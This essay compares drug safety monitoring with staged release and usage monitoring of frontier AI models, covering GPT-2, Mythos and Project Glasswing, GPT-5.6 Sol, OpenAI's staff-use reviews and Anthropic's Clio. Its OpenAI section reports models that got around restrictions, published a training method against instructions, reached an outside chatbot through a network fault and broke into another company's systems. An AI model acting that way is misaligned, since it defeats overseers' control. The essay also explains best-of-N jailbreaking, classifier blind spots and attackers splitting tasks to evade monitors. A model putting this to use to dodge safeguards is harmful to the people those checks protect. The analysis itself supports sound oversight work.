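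For an individual case, the most direct check is to stop the drug and see whether the reaction goes away, and sometimes to give the drug again and see whether the reaction returns. Giving the drug again is not an option after a stroke or a birth defect. Assessors then grade how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction, on a scale from certain to unlikely, with further categories for cases they cannot judge.

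### Searching health records

People report a harm only if they suspect the drug caused it. In 2007 the US Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that could look for harms in ordinary health records. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes how the resulting system, Sentinel, works. Insurers convert their claims records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. The centre sends every insurer the same analysis program. Each insurer runs it and returns only summary figures, which the centre combines. In April 2024 the network covered 128.7 million people with active insurance. Because the records include patients who took a drug without being harmed, analysts can calculate the rate of harm and compare it with the rate in similar patients on another drug.

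Most Sentinel studies test a suspicion raised elsewhere. For example, FDA staff read a published report of one infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on a beta-blocker, a heart drug that doctors also use for a type of birthmark. They used Sentinel to measure how many children take beta-blockers and how often low blood sugar follows, and they changed the labels of the whole class based on this and other evidence. Other questions have taken years. In 2019, data from a pregnancy registry suggested that the sleep-disorder drugs modafinil and armodafinil might cause heart defects. Sentinel analyses in 2019 and 2020 found no link. In 2022 the FDA ordered an analysis of other birth defects, which also found no link, and in September 2025 it was still reviewing that result.

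Sentinel can also search without a specific harm in mind, by scanning thousands of diagnoses for any that occur more often than expected after people start a drug. The pilot searches required at least 25,000 new users. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, the search flagged nausea, constipation and weight loss, all of which doctors knew about or would expect in such patients. By the end of 2024, such searches had led to two alerts that the FDA thought worth investigating, and it closed both after a preliminary look. Sentinel is one of the world's largest medical databases, but searching it this way had not yet revealed a new harm that led to action. However, the FDA has run such searches on only eight products, and it chose widely used drugs that were less likely to have unknown harms.

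Even when regulators know which harm to look for, their records often lack the data to assess it. The Sentinel System (2024) reported that the FDA judged its main claims database inadequate for 197 of 330 safety concerns raised between 2016 and 2021, often because treatment bills contain too little clinical detail. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), a summary of talks with industry, lists 784 analyses completed since 2016, which contributed to only 12 label changes and one withdrawal. Analyses that clear a drug are also useful. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA concluded in 17 studies that it did not need to act.

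When reports and Sentinel data are not enough to assess a serious risk, US law allows the FDA to make the manufacturer run a study. The FDA can require a clinical trial only if a study that just observes patients would not be enough. It routinely issues these orders when it approves a drug. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 carried at least one at the time of approval.

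### How many years it takes

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and public safety notices. They found 123 of these events, three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 drugs (32%). The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half ranged from 2.5 to 6 years. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs that had received accelerated approval, which rests on provisional evidence, and among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its decision deadline.

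The 2007 law that created Sentinel was supposed to speed this up. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers all 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and compares those approved before and after the law took effect. Among drugs that drew a safety action within five years of approval, the median time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That comparison leaves out every drug whose problems emerged later or not at all. When the analysis included all the drugs and adjusted for differences between them, the estimated time was still shorter after the law, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no change. The share of drugs with an action in the first five years also fell, from 20.7% to 14.4%. The newer drugs may have been safer, or the FDA may have acted on fewer of the problems that took longer to emerge, and these figures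 can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, separated the time taken to notice a harm from the time taken to respond to it. They studied drugs that companies or regulators eventually withdrew somewhere in the world. For each drug, they searched for the year of launch, the first published report of the reaction that led to withdrawal, and the first withdrawal in any country. The median gap between the first report and the first withdrawal was six years across all 462 products. For the 286 launched after 1960, the median was three years, and a quarter took eight years or more.

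| Drugs | Interval | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the US 2001–2010 (Downing and colleagues) | Approval to first safety event | 4.2 years |
| Approved in the US after March 2008, with an action within five years (Doernberg and colleagues) | Approval to first safety action | 1.8 years |
| Launched after 1960 and later withdrawn (Onakpoya and colleagues) | Launch to first report | 4 years |
| The same drugs | First report to first withdrawal | 3 years |
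| The same drugs | Launch to first withdrawal | 10 years |

(The last three medians do not add up because each describes a separate, very uneven set of intervals.)

Onakpoya and colleagues found that first reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, which they attributed mainly to better monitoring. Some of the improvement must come from the study's design. It covered withdrawals up to 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within eight years. For drugs launched after 1960, the gap between report and withdrawal did not shrink consistently, even though the same design flaw should have made it appear to. Nor did early reports lead to early withdrawals. The researchers blame the difficulty of proving cause and inconsistent enforcement. Case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of the withdrawals, so for much of the delay regulators were not waiting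 for a large trial to settle the matter. And 179 products were withdrawn in only one country, so doctors elsewhere may have gone on prescribing them.

Withdrawal is the slowest and most drastic response, so patients went without any protection for less than these ten years. A warning may have come much earlier, though it works only if doctors read it and change what they prescribe.

### Rofecoxib, RotaShield and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

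A regulator can know about a possible harm for years without establishing whether the drug causes it, as happened with the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In 2000 Merck reported a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, in which heart attacks were four to five times as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib damaged the heart or naproxen protected it. Merck argued that naproxen was protective. The FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002. The question was settled by a trial of nearly 2,600 people that Merck was running to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Compared with a placebo, the drug roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and the difference emerged only after 18 months of treatment.

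Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004, more than five years after approval and about four years after the first warning. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Voluntary reports did little to reveal the harm because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis.

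US health officials found signs of harm from the RotaShield vaccine less than a year after its approval. The FDA licensed it in August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with one of about 4,600 who got a placebo. The difference could have been due to chance, but the label mentioned the condition and officials knew to watch for it. By early July 1999, the national vaccine database held 15 reports of intussusception. On July 16, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine until investigators knew more, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

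Those 15 reports alone did not show that the vaccine caused the condition. Doctors had given perhaps 1.5 million doses, and at the normal rate of the condition, 14 to 16 infants would have developed it within a week of a dose by coincidence. Only 12 of the reported cases fell in that week. But officials knew that the database captured only a fraction of real cases, and 13 of the 15 had followed the first of three doses, which coincidence would not explain. Early figures from other sources also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk. The CDC had already acted by the time its investigators had compared 429 infants who had had the condition with 1,763 who had not. They found that the risk was about 22 times higher from 3 to 14 days after a first dose, and estimated roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 9,500 vaccinated infants.

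The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine on February 27, 2021, and 45 days later, on April 13, the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing its use. By then about 6.8 million people in the United States had received it. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, and one of them had died. In an earlier trial of about 44,000 people, there had been one such case among the vaccinated, which was too few to establish that the vaccine was the cause.

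Several circumstances helped officials decide so quickly. Clots with low platelets are so unusual that six cases stood out, whereas six heart attacks would have gone unnoticed. The clots began within about two weeks of a single dose, given on a recorded date. The vaccine's authorisation required vaccinators to report serious events, so officials did not have to rely on voluntary reports. European regulators had just linked the same condition to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology, so American doctors could recognise it. Doctors also needed to know quickly that heparin, a usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse. The country had two other vaccines, so people could still be vaccinated during a pause.

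The pause was also easy to reverse. Officials ended it after ten days and added a warning, having by then confirmed 15 cases in nearly eight million doses. The April 2021 pause was a quick, provisional decision. Officials took until May 2022 to make a lasting one, which restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. The CDC also stopped the use of RotaShield first and investigated afterwards. For rofecoxib, the equivalent would have been a pause in 2000, when Merck could not rule out that its drug was causing heart attacks. Patients would have lost access to a painkiller for which there were substitutes.

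### How well the comparison fits AI models

These methods depend on three facts about medicines. Patients usually know which drug they took and how much. Pharmacies and insurers can count the users. The tablet also stays the same from year to year, so investigators can count a case from 1999 together with one from 2004.

Use of hosted AI models is easier to count than use of drugs. The developer's servers can log every request to the second, while Sentinel has to infer from insurance bills which drugs people took. But information about a model's use and effects is scattered, according to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The companies that host a model know which businesses build on it, those businesses know how their customers use it, and the people it affects know about the damage. Regulators mostly have none of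 this information. The essay calls for governments to compel companies to share it, and points out that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies. For open-weight models there may be nothing to share, because nobody counts the copies or sees what people do with them.

A more serious problem is that AI systems change quickly. The shortest median in the table, 1.8 years, is longer than many AI models stay in general use, and a new tool can add a capability without changing the model. Evidence about one version may therefore not apply to the next. Balendran and colleagues propose that every incident report state the exact version of the AI system, the other software around it and how the data reached it. They also want regular safety updates like those that drug companies must file. They add that AI systems are easier to update than drugs. A developer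 can add a safeguard to a hosted model, whereas Merck could not alter rofecoxib to remove its risk to the heart. Finding a harm in one product can also shorten the search in a similar one, as the AstraZeneca cases did for Johnson & Johnson.

All drug reporting depends on connecting an injury to a product, and that connection is lost when an AI model harms people who never used it. A patient with a rash can tell a doctor what drugs they took, but a hospital that loses its files to a hacker doesn't know which model the hacker used, if any. Doctors fail to report 94% of reactions, largely through oversight and doubt. The share of deliberate misuse that goes unreported could be close to 100%, and reminders wouldn't lower it because the people responsible want to hide what they did. Stein and Dunlop suggest tracing AI output through watermarks and logs of what AI agents do. This might reconnect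 some injuries to a product, but it would do little about a user who runs an open-weight model and removes the watermarks.

Some AI users look for dangerous abilities, whereas most patients don't look for side effects. Onakpoya and colleagues count 52 products that regulators or companies withdrew over abuse and dependence, so drug regulators have some experience with people who seek out a harmful effect. But most of those people mainly hurt themselves, and the effect they wanted was usually already known. A warning about an AI capability may tell an attacker what to try, whereas a warning about a side effect helps patients avoid it.

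The same problem undermines Balendran and colleagues' proposal that every medical AI system come with a table of side effects like the one in European drug leaflets. The leaflets sort side effects by frequency, from "very common" (at least one patient in ten) to "very rare" (fewer than one in 10,000). That makes sense for a program that misreads scans. But the frequency of help with cyberattacks among ordinary users would be tiny and almost irrelevant, because the risk comes from people who ask for it on purpose.

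Separating errors from misuse resolves much of the disagreement. Balendran and colleagues write mainly about AI in health care, where the comparison with drugs is close because a system has a stated purpose, trained staff operate it and the injured person is a patient with a medical record. They add that doctors widely prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, so being a "black box" doesn't rule out monitoring an AI system in this way. They think the same ideas apply outside medicine, but their examples don't include a user who is trying to cause harm. Stein and Dunlop argue more modestly that monitoring after sale is normal wherever public safety is at stake, and they admit that its results vary. In health care, incident reporting works best when a standard corrective action follows. Accident investigation has cut transport deaths sharply, but only in rich countries.

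The vaccine cases support deciding in advance how to respond to a report. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the monitoring plan before deployment, with alert thresholds, named people responsible and criteria for going back to an earlier version. RotaShield had something like such a plan, since officials had chosen the condition to watch before the vaccine went on sale. An AI developer could likewise decide before release to watch a capability that its tests had left in doubt.

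Testers can often demonstrate an AI capability on a practice network without injuring anyone, and can repeat the attempt a thousand times by the next morning. This is a large advantage over drug monitoring. People had to have heart attacks before anyone could learn that rofecoxib damages the heart, and settling the question took a trial of nearly 2,600 people in which the difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The PRR likewise needs at least three cases of illness before it raises an alarm. An AI regulator that copied the drug system and waited for reports of injury would therefore give up its best chance of catching a problem early.

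## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and decides before each step whether to continue. The first step may include a few dozen employees or customers, and the last usually includes everyone. Starting small lets the developer look for dangerous capabilities while only a few people could misuse them.

Before a stage opens, the developer chooses the users and decides what to record about their use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for the company's most restricted model, describes a default of keeping data for 30 days for safety monitoring. But some security customers already have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data, and eligible ones can keep those agreements until Anthropic finishes a system that runs the monitoring on the customer's own storage. Anthropic may therefore have the least data on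 some of the people who have the most dangerous version of the model.

At the end of a stage, someone compares the records and the testers' results with the standard for moving to the next stage. If the evidence doesn't meet the standard, or a problem appears later, the developer can return to an earlier stage by removing users, restoring a safeguard or disconnecting a tool.

A developer can release a model in stages by varying who uses it, what safeguards it has or which tools it can use. The developer can give the same product to a few approved customers first, or give different groups the same model with more or fewer safeguards. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model reserved for vetted security companies and researchers, to make it more permissive, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The developer can also control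 what the model can reach, such as the internet or a company's source code. Changing the users and the tools at once makes it harder to trace the cause of an unexpected result.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, which wrote fairly convincing prose. When OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on November 5. OpenAI limited capability at each stage through the model's size rather than through safeguards. Four university research groups studied the larger versions during the staged release.

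In November OpenAI reported that readers in a survey by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

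OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps because it had published the weights. A developer can avoid this for a while by hosting a model before publishing its weights. OpenAI also did not fully control the timetable. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a replication of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

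The best-documented recent case began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. According to Willison (2026), a software developer's commentary from that day, the company's reason was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

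Anthropic gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 6,202 of these flaws were in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The partners could now find flaws faster than anyone could verify and repair them.

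On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

These findings are more informative about the world's software than about the model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it already knew that the model could find such flaws, so the 10,000 flaws were not evidence of a capability it had missed. The partners did show how much skilled people could achieve with that capability on real code, which is hard to learn from practice exercises. They also found that repairs were the bottleneck. This matters for deciding when to widen access, because an attacker with the same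 model could still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, a week after the expansion, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, although it had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said these safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless requests. A small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

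The timing is odd because a week earlier, on June 2, Anthropic had written that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Giving up precision probably explains the change, since Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block too much. But outsiders can't tell from the two announcements how much the safeguards had improved in that week and how much Anthropic had relaxed its standard. A US government order then forced Anthropic to withdraw both models for several weeks.

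Anthropic has kept the split in later versions, and the public seems to lose little by it for most work. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

However, the split does little to expose weak safeguards, because people who use a model with a safeguard lifted cannot find out that the safeguard fails. However long the Mythos partners work, they will learn little about whether Fable's protections hold. Large numbers of hostile users first tried those protections when Fable 5 went on general release.

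### The thirteen days of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI divided its next release by user group. On June 26, 2026, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to about 20 partners that the US government had individually approved. According to The Next Web (2026), no American company had previously launched a leading model under a government-managed access list. The government had asked for the limit while it worked out a system for vetting models under a June 2 executive order.

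In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT‑5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that such tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gives that uncertainty as one reason for releasing Sol in phases.

The partners used Sol with safeguards on. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, automatic filters checked its answers as it wrote them, and in riskier cases a larger model reviewed the conversation and could withhold the answer. OpenAI wanted to know whether these safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks, mostly looking for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.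 Human testers were to continue for two more weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

Quartz (2026) reported that public access began on July 9, after the government approved it. The restricted stage had lasted 13 days. OpenAI set no pass mark for that stage in its launch announcement, such as a maximum number of successful jailbreaks, so an outsider cannot tell whether it ended because of the evidence or because a set date had arrived.

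### OpenAI's reviews before the public stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence needed to enter |
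|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated system with no internet | Isolation and monitoring | (first stage) |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code | Trained behaviour, filters, monitoring | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and is easy to monitor, including replays of past coding sessions |
| Release | Whatever customers connect | Trained behaviour, filters, investigation of suspicious accounts | Further safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside testing for the most capable models |

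OpenAI considers giving staff access to a model a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the company's own systems. Staff use can also reveal problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which a limited group of staff had been using. The model got around restrictions in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

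Moving a model back a stage does not retract anything that has already left the company. The model had posted a new training method on a public website against instructions. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already seen the method and were using it in their own work. The method was harmless, but a working cyberattack would have spread just as easily.

A later incident gives a rough idea of how long a reversal takes. On September 20 a model in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause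 the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A stop order now cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds, so nearly all of a delay like September's would come from people deciding whether to stop the job.

### Who finds what

Trusted testers are best placed to find missed capabilities. A security company has specialists, its own software and real systems to test, and it can use far more computing power on one problem than an evaluator with hundreds of tasks. GPT-4o's overlooked hacking skill was found after this kind of patient, ordinary effort. Staff have similar advantages, and they also use the model all day for work that nobody designed as a test.

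The same people are unlikely to find unblocked capabilities. They have contracts and reputations to protect, and most have no reason to trick the model into answering. During a preview like Sol's, they will mainly report safeguards that block honest work. Developers can hire people to attack the safeguards, as OpenAI did, but a hired team will try fewer tricks than millions of members of the public, some of whom badly want the answer. The public is therefore likely to find most of the jailbreaks.

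Added capabilities also come mostly from the public or from researchers outside the programme, because someone first has to build the new tool or method. A small group with wide tool access may find a few of them early. Ordinary users will also find some missed capabilities, especially in fields that no tester thought to examine.

A developer who wants to find all three kinds therefore needs a different stage for each: one where skilled users work with few safeguards, one where hired attackers face all the safeguards, and one where monitoring continues after public release. Adding more people of the same sort to the first two stages would increase the amount of testing but not make it much more varied.

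### Weeks of testing against months of discovery

Critics can point out that these stages are short. The interval from first access to public release was almost nine months for GPT-2, nine weeks for Fable 5 (counting from Mythos Preview), and 13 days for Sol. Drug regulators take years to find many harms, and someone may invent a new prompting method long after a stage has ended.

Part of the reply is that the right measure is requests, not days. Suppose Sol's 20 partners together made 100,000 requests a day. Over 13 days, they would make 1.3 million requests and have a 73% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. Skilled testers who search deliberately can do better than that, and a few weeks of their hard work could reveal a good deal about missed capabilities.

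Keeping Sol at 20 partners for another three months would have revealed less about added capabilities than it might seem, because it would have delayed access for many of the people likely to invent new uses for the model. Waiting also helps only for a limited time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. A longer stage is worth having if defenders use it to repair software, but no realistic stage can replace monitoring the model after release.

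### Who decides that a stage is over

A company that earns nothing from the public until it releases a model widely has a reason to shorten the earlier stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees those leaders.

There is some evidence that such checks work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. In August 2026, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It reported that the new security work had brought great cost and delay to its research. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that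 its next model, Astra, could carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this assessment on September 1. But OpenAI made these training decisions soon after one of its research models had broken into another company's systems. They show that OpenAI will accept delay after an alarming event, which is easier than holding back a profitable model when nothing has gone wrong.

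Giving the decision to someone else removes the commercial motive but can introduce other motives. The government decided when Sol's preview ended, and OpenAI objected to making that process permanent because it keeps good tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The objection is fair, but it also serves OpenAI's commercial interest. As a more modest remedy, the developer could publish the conditions for the next stage before the current one begins. Anyone could then see whether the developer had met those conditions or changed them under pressure.

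### The advantage of being let in first

Early access is valuable, and Glasswing's launch partners include some of the world's richest companies. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that did not get the model. Sol's list raised another worry, because a government that approves customers by name could favour its friends.

Anthropic's defence is that it chose partners whose software many people depend on. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Giving Mythos to everyone at once would have been more equal, but attackers would have got it on the same day as defenders. The argument is stronger because defenders were already finding flaws faster than they could fix them.

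The defence is weaker for organisations that must secure their own systems. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most one in a thousand of that number. Anthropic has since opened application programmes for security teams and life scientists, which are fairer than invitations if the criteria are public and small applicants can meet them. A hospital with no security staff will still be among the last to get access. It benefits from the early stages only if its suppliers fix their software and it installs the updates before attackers get a comparable model.

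## Looking for new capabilities in records of real use

Once a model is generally released, its users try far more things than any test team could. The developer can learn from this only through usage monitoring, which means keeping and examining records of what users do. Developers built their monitoring systems mainly to catch people who break the rules, and these systems are poorly suited to finding abilities nobody knew about.

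### What developers keep, and for how long

Monitoring starts with a log of what users ask and what the model answers. Some business customers had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the company stored neither. Under the rule set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps all prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 came out. The change affected only organisations with zero retention, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer apps.

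Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't connect the 300 requests, nearly all of which the model refused. With the whole series on file, an analyst can easily see that one person is trying to break the safeguard. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published later that June, Anthropic conceded that the rule had "real costs" with customers but said it helped staff study and fix jailbreaks.

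Within three months, Anthropic had softened the rule. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, had found it hard to use a model whose developer kept their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data and send any alerts to the customer's staff, without anyone at Anthropic having to read the data. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn of 2026. A month before Anthropic changed course, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring its strongest models without retaining customers' prompts or outputs, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

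A 30-day log is more useful for catching an attack in progress than for investigating a new capability. Suppose a researcher publishes a new prompting method three months after a model's release. The developer can check whether anyone used the method in the past month, but not whether anyone used it in the first two months. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for longer, but its filters would probably not have flagged a method that nobody knew about.

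### Classifiers, clusters and investigators

Automated classifiers examine conversations first, estimating how likely each one is to break a particular rule. Developers use them to block answers and to choose conversations for review. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers by having a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, and comparing the ratings with the classifiers' decisions, topic by topic.

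The classifiers and the model's ratings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so some of these errors may be the model's.

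Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues used for this comparison, groups conversations by topic so that analysts can find patterns without reading each one. A model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user's task was, and leaves out private details. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and then groups similar answers with a standard algorithm called k-means. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. Finally, Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

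Clio identified the right category 94% of the time in a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so grouping even millions of conversations is affordable.

When Anthropic studies general trends, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any summary that contains private information. Safety investigations omit both protections, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. In one investigation, Clio grouped many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but further checks showed that the accounts were working together to abuse the service. Clio also revealed accounts reselling access to Claude.

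Human investigators take over when a group looks suspicious. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not act against accounts based on Clio's output alone, because a group can include innocent users. Under the 2026 retention rule, a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each access. If they confirm serious misuse, Anthropic can ban the accounts, warn the victims and the authorities, and improve the classifiers.

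### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025, this process uncovered a spying operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a small number of them. The operators claimed to be testing defences for a security firm, and they divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per target.

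According to Anthropic's full report, the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified organisations that had been attacked. Anthropic told the public on November 13, about two months after detection. It gave no start date for the campaign, so the time from first attack to detection is unknown. The group had enough time to steal data and, the evidence suggests, to hand its access to other teams.

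Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran what CyberScoop, a security news site, calls an "exploit foundry". The report came out on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, so it may have appeared up to nine months after Anthropic disrupted an operation. Anthropic also shared intelligence directly with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

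These cases are a poor guide to how quickly monitoring usually works. Anthropic chose them as the "most notable and novel" it had found, according to a news story on the website of the radio station WDBO, and it could not report operations that nobody detected. A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its analysts concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the model's work, and no longer for their technical skill. Anthropic updated its classifiers accordingly.

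Before the 2025 campaign, Anthropic's own tests had shown Claude's hacking skills doubling in six months, but the company was struck by how quickly attackers used such skills on a large scale. It learned this from a crime that was already under way, much as regulators learned about the risks of rofecoxib from heart attacks in patients taking it.

### Noticing success beyond the tests

A search for missed capabilities would look for success at tasks above the level recorded in pre-release tests, whether or not the user broke any rules. For example, a security engineer might ask a model to break into her own company's practice network, and it might succeed in an afternoon. If the model had failed on similar networks before release, this may be the day's most important conversation for the search. A good misuse classifier would not flag it, because such classifiers detect broken rules and she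 had permission.

The developer would first need a record of what the model could do in tests that it can compare with real work. For each kind of task, the record would show the hardest example the model completed, how reliably it did so, and what tools and computing power it used. Difficulty could be measured by how long a task would take a skilled person, as the UK AI Security Institute does. The developer would then have to estimate the difficulty of each real session on the same scale. Clio's method could be adapted for this, since analysts choose the questions that a model answers about each conversation.

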